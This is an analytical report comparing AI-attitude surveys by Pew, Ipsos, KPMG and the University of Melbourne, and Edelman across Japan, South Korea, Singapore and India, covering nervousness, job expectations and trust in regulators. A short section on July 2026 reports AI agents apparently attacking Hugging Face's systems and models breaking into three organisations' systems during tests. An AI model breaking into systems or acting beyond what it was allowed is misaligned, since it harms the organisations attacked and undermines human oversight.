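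Israel was the only country in 2026 where Pew found more people mainly excited than mainly concerned. In South Korea, 21% were mainly excited and 18% mainly concerned, but a 3-point gap could be due to chance in a sample of this size, and Pew presumably treated it as a tie. The finding also implies that excitement did not clearly outweigh concern in Singapore, which Pew had left out in 2025. That is less enthusiasm than one would expect from a public often described as among the most optimistic in the world.

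In Singapore, 53% of people had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 13% in India, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). Another 29% of Indians had heard a little and 39% nothing at all, according to Singh's *India less worried about AI job losses than richer nations, data shows*. The remaining 19% or so did not answer. All of these figures are within a few points of those for 2025. Awareness grew in 11 of the 25 countries with figures for both years, by as much as 14 points in Nigeria, but India had no similar increase.

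Pew's new question asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. This is closer to a forecast of harm than anything in the 2025 survey, and the four countries gave very different answers:

- In South Korea, 76% expected fewer jobs, according to ETV Bharat's *AI And Its Impact On Jobs* (2026). Only Australia was as pessimistic.
- In Singapore the figure was 46%, as reported by Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*. The median for high-income countries was 55%, and Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) calls Singapore an outlier for its wealth.
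- In India, 29% expected fewer jobs, 21% more jobs and 12% little difference, while 35% were unsure.

Singapore's average was moderate, but adults under 35 were 24 percentage points more likely than those aged 50 and over to expect fewer jobs, one of the widest age gaps in the survey. In India the gap was 13 points (33% against 20%). Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) notes that older people are more often unsure about jobs, but not generally more hopeful.

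On whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, 39% of Indians were unsure, more than gave any single forecast. Headlines that describe India as "less worried" than rich countries are accurate about the share who expect harm, but only a minority of Indians expected AI to create jobs, and people were most often unsure about that too.

South Koreans were among the least likely people in the survey to say they were mainly concerned about AI, even though about three-quarters expected it to destroy jobs and around four in ten or more expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor. Pew found a similar combination elsewhere. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI felt more positive about it, and in around half of the countries they were also more likely to expect job losses.

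So a person can expect serious harm from AI without choosing "more concerned than excited". If 76% of a country can expect mass job losses while fewer than one in five people are mainly concerned, a low level of concern on Pew's question is weak evidence of how much harm people expect, and even weaker evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

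## The Ipsos AI Monitor and the shift in attitudes since ChatGPT

Unlike Pew, Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately. It also began its yearly AI Monitor before ChatGPT came out, so the survey is the best record of how attitudes have changed in Japan and South Korea.

### What Ipsos asks, and whom

The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) presents the first edition of the Monitor, for which Ipsos surveyed 19,504 adults in 28 countries on the Forum's behalf. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the survey's wording. Respondents read that AI means "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence", then rated their agreement with a list of statements about products and services that use it.

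Three of those statements matter most here: such products make the respondent nervous, they make the respondent excited, and they have more benefits than drawbacks. The last works like a balance question. Ipsos added the statement about excitement only in 2023, so there is no measure of it from before ChatGPT. The first edition also left out Singapore.

Ipsos normally reports the total who agree, combining those who agree strongly with those who agree less strongly. Its count of nervous people therefore includes both someone who feels a little uneasy about a shopping app and someone who is deeply worried about AI.

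In 2026 Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries on its online platform, including about 1,000 in Japan, 1,000 in India, 500 in South Korea and 500 in Singapore. The Japanese sample excluded people over 74, who make up roughly a sixth of the population. In Pew's national sample, older Japanese people were more concerned about AI than younger ones, so Ipsos probably understates Japanese nervousness slightly.

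### The 2026 results

Ipsos ran the 2026 survey from 20 March to 3 April. The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares, as explained below.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks | Both excited and nervous (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 80% | 42–63% |
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 67% | 14–40% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | 68% | 19–58% |
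| Japan | 47% | 31% | 50% | 0–31% |

If $e$ is the percentage who are excited and $n$ the percentage who are nervous, the percentage $b$ who are both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; e+n-100) \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min(e,n).$$

In India the two shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents agreed with both statements. Ipsos reports that this overlap is common worldwide, but India is the only one of the four countries where the shares are high enough to guarantee a large one.

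By the same arithmetic, between 22% and 53% of respondents in Japan agreed with neither statement. Ipsos (2025) had already called Japan "a bit of an outlier" for its low scores on both. There are at least three possible reasons, none of which assumes that people have looked into AI's dangers and found them small.

Japanese respondents were more likely to give no opinion than those in the other three countries. In 2025, 29% agreed that AI products made them nervous and 54% disagreed, leaving 17% who did neither, compared with 10% in India and 4% in both South Korea and Singapore. This explains only part of why fewer people in Japan said they were nervous. Among people who gave an opinion, 35% of Japanese respondents were nervous, compared with 42% in South Korea, 60% in Singapore and 72% in India.

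Japanese respondents were also the least likely of those in the 30 countries surveyed in 2025 to say they had a good understanding of what AI is, with 41% agreeing and 48% disagreeing. Only 38% said they knew which products and services use AI, so most of the people Ipsos asked about their feelings towards such products did not say they knew which products those were. Pew found in the same year that Japan had the largest share of adults who had heard a lot about AI. Many Japanese people seem to hear a lot about AI without feeling that they understand it.

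The remaining reason is that people in Japan may expect AI to change little. The first edition of the Monitor listed 13 areas of life, such as education, safety and employment, and asked respondents which of them AI would change most for their family in the next three to five years. Japanese respondents picked 2.03 areas on average, the fewest of any country, while South Koreans picked 3.17 and Indians 3.92. In Japan 29% picked none, the highest share of any country. People who expect AI to hardly affect their lives have little reason to be nervous or excited about it. However, Ipsos collected these answers at the end of 2021, and expectations may have risen since.

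In the first edition, Ipsos also asked whether AI would make various areas better or worse, including "safety". Majorities in India (76%), Japan (71%) and South Korea (65%) expected safety to improve. The question was about the safety of respondents and their families and gave no examples, so people could have been thinking of security cameras or cars that brake by themselves rather than the dangers of AI.

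Heavy use of AI is also weak evidence that people feel safe with it. Ipsos's Asia-Pacific summary (2026) reports that majorities in every market surveyed in the region use AI tools even though they do not always trust them. Ipsos's Indian press release (2026) puts the share in India at 67%, and reports that 63% said they do not always check what the tools produce.

### Expectations for jobs

South Korea has the widest gap between feelings about AI products and expectations of what AI will do. Although 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI products, only 14% thought AI would improve the job market and 55% thought it would make it worse. At least 29% must therefore have been excited about AI products while expecting AI to worsen the job market.

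If 55% of South Koreans expected AI to worsen the job market and only 40% said AI products made them nervous, at least 15% expected this harm without saying they were nervous. The nervousness question is therefore as weak a guide to expectations of harm as Pew's question on concern.

South Koreans were pessimistic about AI's effect on work before ChatGPT. In the first edition, 19% said that AI would make employment better for them and their family, tied with Turkey for the lowest share in the 28 countries. The share was 22% in Japan and 59% in India. Pew's finding that 76% of South Koreans expect fewer jobs over 20 years is consistent with this earlier pessimism.

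Indian respondents were more hopeful about the economy, with 65% expecting AI to improve it. Yet 58% thought AI could replace their own role, and the Indian press release also says 78% expected it to change how they do their jobs within five years. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports similar concern in a separate survey of internet users. Two-thirds of those in South Korea and India felt AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in China and the United States.

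Ipsos noted in 2025 that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where people expect it to help the economy, and called this perhaps the most compelling explanation of the differences between countries. It had also considered trust in governments to regulate AI, and had ruled out the median age of the population. India fits the economic explanation well. South Korea fits it only if many people there expect the economy to grow while jobs disappear, and those expectations are compatible.

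Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), whose chapter on public opinion draws heavily on Ipsos, appears to be mistaken in saying that more than 60% of people in Japan, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. The claim rests on a separate survey by Ipsos and Google, not the Monitor, and the accompanying chart covers a different question, whether it matters more to advance science and medicine or to protect industries through regulation. The text also says that 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, yet no country in the chart has more than 54% on the side of protecting industries. The Monitor's 14% and 55%, or Pew's figures, are better guides to what South Koreans expect for jobs.

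### Nervousness before and after ChatGPT

The table tracks the three statements through every edition of the Monitor. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Ipsos' 2025 report. India is missing because Ipsos changed how it samples the country, from an online panel in the first edition to IndiaBus in 2023, a survey that mixes interview methods.

| Country and statement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
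|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: nervous | 20% | 23% | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| Japan: excited | not asked | 51% | 47% | 46% | 47% |
| Japan: more benefits | 42% | 52% | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| South Korea: nervous | 32% | 44% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| South Korea: excited | not asked | 76% | 73% | 69% | 74% |
| South Korea: more benefits | 62% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Singapore: nervous | not surveyed | 53% | 56% | 58% | 58% |
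| Singapore: excited | not surveyed | 65% | 64% | 67% | 61% |
| Singapore: more benefits | not surveyed | 64% | 66% | 73% | 68% |

Ipsos did the interviews for the 2022 edition in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. It held the next round about 18 months later, between 26 May and 9 June 2023 (Ipsos, *AI is making the world more nervous*, 2023). All the later rounds took place in spring, roughly a year apart. The 2024 interviews ran from mid-April to early May (Ipsos, *Friend and foe?*, 2024).

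Online panels have no true margin of error, but the formula for random samples gives a rough idea of which changes to ignore. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares in two editions and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people surveyed, the margin on the change at the usual 95% level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

Assuming that earlier editions had the same sample sizes as the 2026 edition, a change in Japan has to be larger than about four percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. In South Korea and Singapore, where Ipsos surveys only 500 people each, it has to be larger than about six.

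Ipsos says that attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 editions, which it attributes to the arrival of ChatGPT, and have not changed much since. The global averages fit that timing. Ipsos reported at the time that the average share of people who were nervous, across the countries surveyed, rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 50% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. The list of countries changed slightly, but Ipsos (2024) found an increase in every country it could compare between the first two editions.

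South Korea followed this pattern closely. Nervousness there rose by 12 points between the first two editions, about twice the change that chance could easily produce, and has stayed at 40% since 2024. Excitement slipped from 76% to 69% between 2023 and 2025, then recovered to 74%. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks has hardly changed since 2023.

Japan did not follow the pattern. Nervousness rose by only three points between the first two editions, the period in which Ipsos locates the sudden movement, and that rise could be chance. It then rose by eight points over the next three years. The overall rise looks like a steady climb of two to three points a year, with no obvious jump when ChatGPT arrived.

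In Japan, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 42% to 52% in 2023, far more than chance would explain, and has since settled at about 50%. In South Korea the same measure rose by only four points. The arrival of chatbots seems to have made South Koreans more nervous and Japanese people more convinced of the benefits, a difference that a single global average hides.

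Excitement in Japan has been flat or slightly lower since 2023. Nervousness kept rising, so excitement's lead over it fell from 28 points in 2023 to 16 in 2026. At that rate, the two would be level in about four years, though a linear projection from four data points is not very reliable.

Singapore can't be used to test Ipsos' statement, because the company did not survey it before 2023. Nervousness has since risen from 53% to 58%, which could be chance. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose nine points by 2025, probably a real change, and then fell five. Excitement dropped from 67% to 61% in the last year, about the largest drop that chance could explain. The AI Index described Singapore as one of the world's most optimistic countries based on results from 2025, when excitement led nervousness by nine points. A year later the lead was three points, and Ipsos named Singapore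 alongside South Korea as a place where concern about the wider job market is much stronger. The next edition should show whether Singaporeans are becoming less positive about AI.

Even in South Korea, the timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, because other things happened in those 18 months. Researchers and executives published their statement about extinction on 30 May 2023, four days after Ipsos began interviewing for that year's edition, and newspapers had been covering AI's dangers for months. Some of the extra nervousness could come from those warnings, some from using a chatbot and some from worry about jobs, and the survey has no question that separates these causes.

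Nervousness in Japan rose only three points in that period, less than one might expect if the warnings had reached the public widely. People may have heard the warnings without becoming more nervous, few may have heard them, or those who took them seriously may not have connected them with the "products and services" in the question. The trend doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others.

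### The jump in India and the AI Index

The AI Index reports that nervousness about AI rose more in India than in any other country between 2024 and 2025, by 14 points, while excitement rose by only two. In the Ipsos report, nervousness in India rose from 51% to 65%, and the next largest increase was 11 points, in Hungary.

The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting year. The share of Indian respondents nervous about AI products was 53% in 2022, 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 65% in 2025 and 63% in 2026, though the sampling method changed during the series. The headline increase of 14 points is measured from 2024, when the share was unusually low. Measured from 2023, the increase to 2025 is seven points. Most Indian respondents were nervous in every edition, and the share was higher in the last two.

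The trend reversed in 2026, when excitement rose 14 points to 79% and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose 13 points to 80%. Nervousness barely changed. The share who said they understood what AI is rose from 67% to 82%. A whole country is unlikely to have learned so much about AI in a year, and Pew found no similar growth in awareness in its national sample, so a change in who took the survey probably explains much of the rise.

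The two 14-point jumps make the Monitor a poor guide to yearly trends in India. Readers of the AI Index alone would conclude that Indians had become much more worried, and readers of only the latest Indian press release, which says that "enthusiasm clearly outweighs concern", that they had become much keener. Either conclusion could be wrong about the public at large.

The AI Index also reports a larger rise in global optimism than Ipsos does. It says that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but Ipsos' own report gives an average of 56% for 2025. Stanford HAI included data for China that Ipsos supplied separately, which might seem to explain the difference. It can't explain all of it if every country counts equally, as in Ipsos' average. Even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, adding China to the other 30 countries would give

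$$\frac{30 \times 56 + 100}{31} \approx 57.4.$$

Optimism probably rose by closer to one or two points than four, and a rise that small is hard to distinguish from no change when the list of countries also changed. The two reports differ by only one point on nervousness, with 52% in the AI Index and 53% from Ipsos.

### Since the break-ins of July 2026

All of these results predate incidents that might have changed people's minds. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI then found that a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, was probably responsible. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly.

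No poll conducted after these disclosures appears to have been published for Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India, so there is no evidence yet on whether attitudes there have changed. Pew released its 2026 results in September but finished interviewing in May. Ipsos finished on 3 April, so its remark that attitudes have changed little since 2023 does not reflect reactions to the break-ins. S&P Global published its findings on jobs in early June.

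The change in attitudes after ChatGPT's release is a weak guide to future changes. Nervousness jumped in South Korea but hardly changed in Japan, though people in both countries had access to the same chatbot. The July incidents also differ from that launch because they took place during tests inside AI companies. The Monitor's wording is about AI products, and a person could find the incidents alarming without becoming more nervous about the products on her phone.

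If Ipsos keeps to its usual schedule, it will run its next survey in March or April 2027, about eight months after the first disclosure. With only 500 respondents each in South Korea and Singapore, a rise in nervousness of four or five points there could not be distinguished from chance, and even a larger rise could be due to news about jobs.

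## The KPMG and University of Melbourne study: trust, benefits and risks

Ipsos asks people whether AI products make them nervous, but not why. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) came closer to an answer by having people rate 13 specific risks. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* reports the answers of 48,340 people in 47 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. They completed the questionnaire online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG and the University of Melbourne funded the study, and the university's team carried it out independently.

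### How the researchers measured trust

Each country had between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents, whom the survey company Dynata recruited from online panels to match the adult population on age, gender and region. The researchers removed people who rushed through the questionnaire or failed attention checks. Where fewer than 5% chose "don't know", they dropped those answers and recalculated the percentages without them.

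Respondents read a definition adapted from the OECD. It described AI as "machine-based systems" that work out from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to answer questions on trust, acceptance, benefits and risks about one of four topics: generative AI (such as chatbots), AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI in general.

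A country's trust score is therefore an average across four different topics. Worldwide, 52% were willing to trust AI in health care, compared with 42% to 45% for the other three. Only about 250 people in each country answered about each topic, so chance could move a result by six points either way, and comparisons between topics within a country are rough.

The researchers defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an AI system. They measured it with seven questions, such as how willing people were to rely on a system's output or share personal information with it. Answers ranged from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" on the combined scale counted as trusting AI.

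The researchers asked separately how far people accepted or approved of the use of AI, and counted everyone who chose "moderately" or higher as accepting it. By that count, 72% of people worldwide accept AI, including 39% who did so only moderately.

### The four countries

The table shows the main results. Trust is rated from 1 to 7, and acceptance and concern from 1 to 5, with higher averages meaning more of each.

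| Measure | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools at least every few months | 92% | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Willing to trust AI | 76% | about 50% | just over 40% | 28% |
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Average acceptance (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Say benefits outweigh risks | 55% | 47% | 49% | 41% |
| Average concern about risks (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

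India was second only to Nigeria on trust. In the study's India summary, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 90% of Indian respondents accepted AI and 94% expected it to bring benefits, while 22% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. These respondents are not typical of India, as 92% used AI tools regularly, while fewer than half of the adults in Pew's national sample said they had heard of AI.

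Of the 47 countries, only Finland was less willing to trust AI than Japan. Japanese respondents also gave the lowest rating of their own knowledge of AI, averaging 2.0 out of 5. Only 21% had any AI training, compared with 64% in India. This fits the Ipsos finding that few people in Japan say they understand AI.

Yet Japan was close to average on whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. In Japan, 41% of respondents thought they do, compared with 42% across all 47 countries and 38% in advanced economies. Many Japanese respondents seem to think that AI is worth having without wanting to rely on it themselves.

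South Korea ranked in the middle on trust in AI, but its respondents were more likely than those in any other advanced economy to say that the benefits outweigh the risks. Singaporeans trusted AI slightly more than South Koreans did but were slightly less likely to see a net benefit.

In all four countries, more people used AI than were willing to trust it. In Japan, at least 22% of respondents must have used AI tools regularly without being willing to trust the kind of AI they were asked about. The minimum was about the same in Singapore.

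The study also found much more worry about AI in Japan than the Ipsos Monitor did. In the study, 70% of Japanese respondents felt worried and 37% felt excited, whereas fewer than 30% were nervous in the Ipsos surveys of 2024 and 2025. The study counted anyone who felt at least "moderately" worried, which may be a lower bar than agreeing with the Ipsos statement.

### Emerging and advanced economies

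The researchers explain most of the national differences by dividing countries into emerging and advanced economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification. They adopted this division after seeing the pattern in their data. India is one of the 17 emerging economies, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore are among the 30 advanced ones.

| Measure | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
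|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% |
| Accept AI | 84% | 65% |
| Use AI tools at least every few months | 80% | 58% |
| Feel excited | 74% | 51% |
| Feel worried | 56% | 64% |
| Say benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 38% |
| Concerned about the listed risks | 78% | 79% |

Gillespie and colleagues list India among six emerging economies with consistently high use, trust and acceptance of AI, and Singapore among five advanced economies with comparatively high scores, along with Norway, Israel, Switzerland and Latvia. South Korea and Japan are on neither list. South Korea's trust score was a little above the average for advanced economies, and Japan's was well below it.

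The last row of the table is the most relevant to the claim about discounting. People in emerging economies were far more likely to trust AI than people in advanced economies, but just as likely to be concerned about its risks. In India, 78% of respondents were concerned about negative outcomes, according to Daily Excelsior's *India leads global peers in AI trust*. Since 76% were willing to trust AI, at least 54% must have been both willing to trust it and concerned.

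The study's statistical model of trust shows the same pattern across individuals. It estimates how strongly different attitudes predict trust when all are considered together. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) in concern about risks went with a fall of only 0.08 standard deviations in trust. The same rise in expected benefits went with a 0.23 rise in trust, and the same rise in confidence in laws and institutions went with a 0.62 rise. All the answers came from the same people at the same time, so the model cannot show what causes trust. However, a high trust score is a poor guide to how concerned someone is about the risks.

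The researchers suggest that people in emerging economies trust AI more because it offers them more, for example by filling gaps where doctors are scarce. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) adds that people there may see AI as a way to speed up economic progress. The World Risk Poll complicates this explanation, because its random samples included people who were not online and it found the most wariness in poorer countries in 2021. The two groups of countries are not the same, and ChatGPT came out between the surveys, but the contrast is a reason to check who answered the later one.

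### What the controls leave out

The researchers write that university graduates were overrepresented in many of their emerging-economy samples, and that online respondents in such countries tend to be younger, more urban and more affluent than the population. They therefore compared countries again after controlling for age and education, and report that the differences between countries and between the two groups of economies remained "significant and meaningful".

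The method, analysis of covariance, estimates what each country's average would be if every country had the same mix of respondents. With education as the only control, the adjusted average for a country is

$$\bar{y}_{\text{adj}} = \bar{y} - \beta\,(\bar{x} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}}),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the country's average trust, $\bar{x}$ is its average level of education, $\bar{x}_{\text{all}}$ is the average across all countries, and $\beta$ is the amount by which trust rises with each step in education. Better-educated people trust AI more, so the adjustment lowers India's score.

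Adjusting for age and education probably did not shrink the trust gap between the two groups of economies much. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers call a difference meaningful only if it accounts for at least 3% of the variation in people's answers. With 17 countries in one group and 30 in the other, that requires a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. The original gap in trust, 57% against 39%, is roughly 0.46 standard deviations. If the researchers applied the same rule after adjusting, age and education can explain at most about a fifth of the gap.

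The researchers controlled only for age and education, although they found that people with higher incomes and people with AI training also trusted AI more. Half of the respondents in emerging economies had some AI training, compared with about a third in advanced economies. The researchers also did not control for living in a city or for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with questionnaire statements. Acquiescence could raise trust scores in some countries more than others.

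Statistical controls cannot make up for people who are missing from the sample. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, and only about ten people out of a thousand had left school at or before the end of lower secondary education. The adjustment therefore estimates what less educated Indians think from those few respondents, all of whom had joined an online panel, and from the pattern in other countries. The study's claim is best read as one about educated internet users, who probably do trust AI more in emerging economies than in advanced ones.

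### The thirteen risks

Respondents rated their concern about each risk, and the researchers counted those who were concerned at least "to a moderate extent". Respondents also said whether they had personally experienced or observed each outcome. The table gives the results for all 47 countries.

| Risk | Concerned | Experienced or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85% | 44% |
| Loss of human interaction and connection | 83% | 55% |
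| Misinformation or disinformation | 82% | 52% |
| Deskilling and dependency | 82% | 48% |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82% | 41% |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81% | 40% |
| Job loss | 80% | 42% |
| System failure | 79% | 46% |
| Human rights being undermined | 79% | 34% |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77% | 54% |
| Disadvantage due to unequal access to AI | 76% | 40% |
| Environmental impact | 69% | 34% |
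| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% | 31% |

The second column is easy to misread. The report's summary says that two in five people have experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI, based on an average of 43% across the 13 risks. However, an endnote explains that the researchers put this question only to people who had experience of the AI topic they had been assigned. That was 59% of those assigned AI in general, 50% for generative AI, 21% for hiring and 18% for health care, or about 37% overall. As a share of everyone surveyed, the average is therefore closer to

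$$0.37 \times 43\% \approx 16\%,$$

or about one person in six. The same applies to the Daily Excelsior's figure that 60% of Indians had experienced a loss of human interaction because of AI.

Concern varied much less between countries than trust did. In India, Singapore, South Korea and Japan, as almost everywhere, the greatest concern was either cybersecurity or the loss of human interaction. The smallest concern in these four countries was either the environment or bias. Singapore had the seventh-highest share of people concerned about cybersecurity, and Japan the fifth-lowest. Japan and China tied for the lowest average concern across all the risks among the 47 countries.

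None of the study's 13 risks is loss of human control over AI, a catastrophe or human extinction. The closest are "manipulation or harmful use", which might include a terrorist designing a virus, and "system failure", which might include a failure that kills many people. But both also cover ordinary problems, such as a scam or a crashed website, so the answers can't be used to measure concern about catastrophes separately.

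The random assignment of topics makes the list even less useful for judging fear of catastrophe. A woman in Singapore who thinks a future AI system could kill everyone might be asked only about the software that managers use to choose job applicants. She could reasonably rate its risks as low, as could someone who had never worried about AI. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether people in the four countries fear extinction from AI, dismiss the possibility or have never thought about it.

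The researchers developed the list through pilot surveys, which included open questions about the benefits and risks of AI. They describe two large pilots, one with 751 people in Britain, the United States and Australia and the other with 793 people in Britain and the United States. They do not report whether any participant mentioned extinction, which is not on the list. Neither pilot included people in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India, so the list may also lack risks that matter more to them.

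### Changes since late 2022

In late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the researchers ran a similar survey in 17 countries, including the four discussed here. Their comparison of the two surveys uses only questions that were the same or very similar in both years. It also leaves out 2024 respondents who were assigned generative AI, which the 2022 survey did not cover. The 2024 averages below therefore differ slightly from those given earlier.

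| Average score, 2022 → 2024 | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI (1–7) | 5.4 → 5.2 | 4.4 → 4.3 | 4.1 → 4.1 | 4.0 → 3.3 |
| Benefits outweigh risks (1–7) | 5.2 → 4.6 | 4.7 → 4.3 | 4.4 → 4.4 | 4.3 → 4.0 |
| Worried (1–5) | 2.6 → 2.8 | 2.6 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Concerned about the listed risks (1–5) | 3.2 → 3.5 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 3.1 → 3.2 |

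Japan had the largest fall in willingness to rely on AI of any of the 17 countries, from 43% of respondents to 21%. Japan's average rating of whether the benefits outweigh the risks also fell slightly, although Ipsos recorded a rise on a similar question over roughly the same period. Both surveys could be right, because Ipsos asked about products, while KPMG respondents answered questions about hiring, health care and AI in general.

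In India, the share of respondents who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks fell from 72% to 55%, one of the largest falls in the study. Educated Indians who use the internet were still among the most favourable people in the world towards AI.

South Korea was the only one of the 17 countries where excitement rose, from 57% to 75%. Worry also rose there. This study is the best evidence of how excited South Koreans were before ChatGPT, because the Ipsos figures on excitement start too late to show it.

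In Singapore and South Korea, worry rose while concern about the listed risks did not change. Similarly, respondents in Japan were more worried than those in most of the 17 countries but less concerned about the listed risks than people almost anywhere else. Perhaps some of the worry was about dangers not on the list, possibly including AI escaping human control. It could also have been a vaguer unease, which seems the likelier explanation in Japan, where people felt they knew the least about AI.

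## Trust in governments and companies to regulate AI

The KPMG study found that confidence in laws and institutions predicted trust in AI far better than concern about its risks did. Commentators who explain Asian attitudes by trust in government similarly argue that people worry less about AI if they think somebody competent is overseeing it. Pew and Ipsos both asked about trust in regulators in 2025, so their results can be used to check how well that explanation fits the four countries.

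### Trust in one's own country and in foreign powers

Pew Research Center asked people how much they trust each of several countries and organisations "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Interviewers offered four levels of trust and a "not sure" option. The table's figures come from Pew's full results and combine the shares who had "a lot of" or "some" trust in each regulator. Pew did not survey Singapore that year.

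| Country | Trust own country | Do not trust own country | Not sure about own country | Trust the United States | Trust the European Union | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 4% | 3% | 64% | 44% | 27% |
| South Korea | 55% | 29% | 15% | 58% | 53% | 21% |
| Japan | 41% | 39% | 21% | 41% | 43% | 7% |

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* that trust in one's own country was highest in India and lowest in Greece. In South Korea, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, the same as the median across the 25 countries. Only Greece, Argentina, Brazil and Italy had lower shares than Japan.

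In India, 71% of people had a lot of trust in their own country to regulate AI. The next highest share was 39%, in Israel. In Japan, only 7% had a lot of trust and 7% had none at all.

South Koreans and Japanese trusted the United States to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own countries. Existing laws do not easily explain this, because the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI in 2025. China had regulated chatbots since 2023, but only 7% of Japanese trusted it to regulate AI. The European Union had passed the broadest AI law, but 37% of Japanese were unsure about it, the highest "not sure" share in the survey for any regulator.

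Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* links trust in these three powers as regulators to how favourably people view them in general. The Indian answers fit this well. 41% of Indians had no trust at all in China to regulate AI, and Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought a deadly border clash in 2020. Most of those respondents were probably not thinking of Chinese AI policy.

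### Trusting a regulator without having heard of AI

Just before these questions, the same interviewers had asked people how much they had heard about AI. In India, 46% said they had heard a lot or a little. Even if every one of them trusted India to regulate AI, they could account for only 46 of the 89 points, so at least

$$89 - 46 = 43$$

percent of Indian adults expressed trust without having said that they had heard of AI.

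The same figures limit how much awareness can have mattered. Of the 54% who had not reported hearing of AI, at least 43 out of 54, or about 80%, said they trusted India to regulate it. Among the 46% who had heard of it, the share was at least

$$\frac{89-54}{46} \approx 76\%.$$

At least three-quarters of both groups gave the same answer, which probably reflected something about India, whether the respondent was a software engineer or had never come across AI.

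The pattern also appears in the question about how people feel about the spread of AI, which 26% of Indians did not answer. All but 11% said shortly afterwards that they trusted India to regulate AI, so at least 15% expressed that trust without having said how they felt about its spread.

Politeness may have raised the 89% figure, since Indian respondents were interviewed face to face and it is awkward to tell a visitor that one's country can't be trusted. But respondents weren't simply agreeing with whatever they heard, because 51% said they did not trust China. The 89% figure probably measures mainly confidence in the nation. It can't show that Indians have examined AI's dangers and concluded that their government has them under control, because many of those respondents had not reported knowing what AI was.

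The figures for Japan and South Korea do not imply any such overlap, because most people in both countries had heard of AI and far fewer expressed trust.

### Trust in the government

In spring 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries how much they agreed with the statement "I trust the government of [their country] to regulate AI responsibly". Singapore had the highest share who agreed, and Japan had the second lowest, one percentage point above the United States.

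| Country | Trust government to regulate AI | Do not | No opinion | Trust government in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 14% | 5% | 76% |
| India | 65% | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| South Korea | 46% | 47% | 6% | 50% |
| Japan | 32% | 51% | 17% | 37% |

The last column comes from Edelman (2026), a yearly online survey of trust in institutions run by the public relations firm Edelman. About 1,200 people in each of 28 countries answered it in October and November 2025. They rated how far they trusted the government "to do what is right" on a nine-point scale, with the top four points counting as trust. The question did not mention AI.

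The four countries rank in the same order for trust in their government to regulate AI (Ipsos) and for trust in their government generally (Edelman). In Singapore, South Korea and Japan, the two figures are within five points of each other, so general trust in government predicts most of the Ipsos results.

In India, the share of people who express trust is 24 points lower in Ipsos' survey than in Pew's, and the share who don't trust is 25%, compared with 4% in Pew's. Ipsos interviewed better-off people in towns and cities, which probably explains part of the difference. The wording may explain some of the rest. Pew asked about trust in India, while Ipsos asked about trust in the government of India, and an opposition voter could trust the first but not the second.

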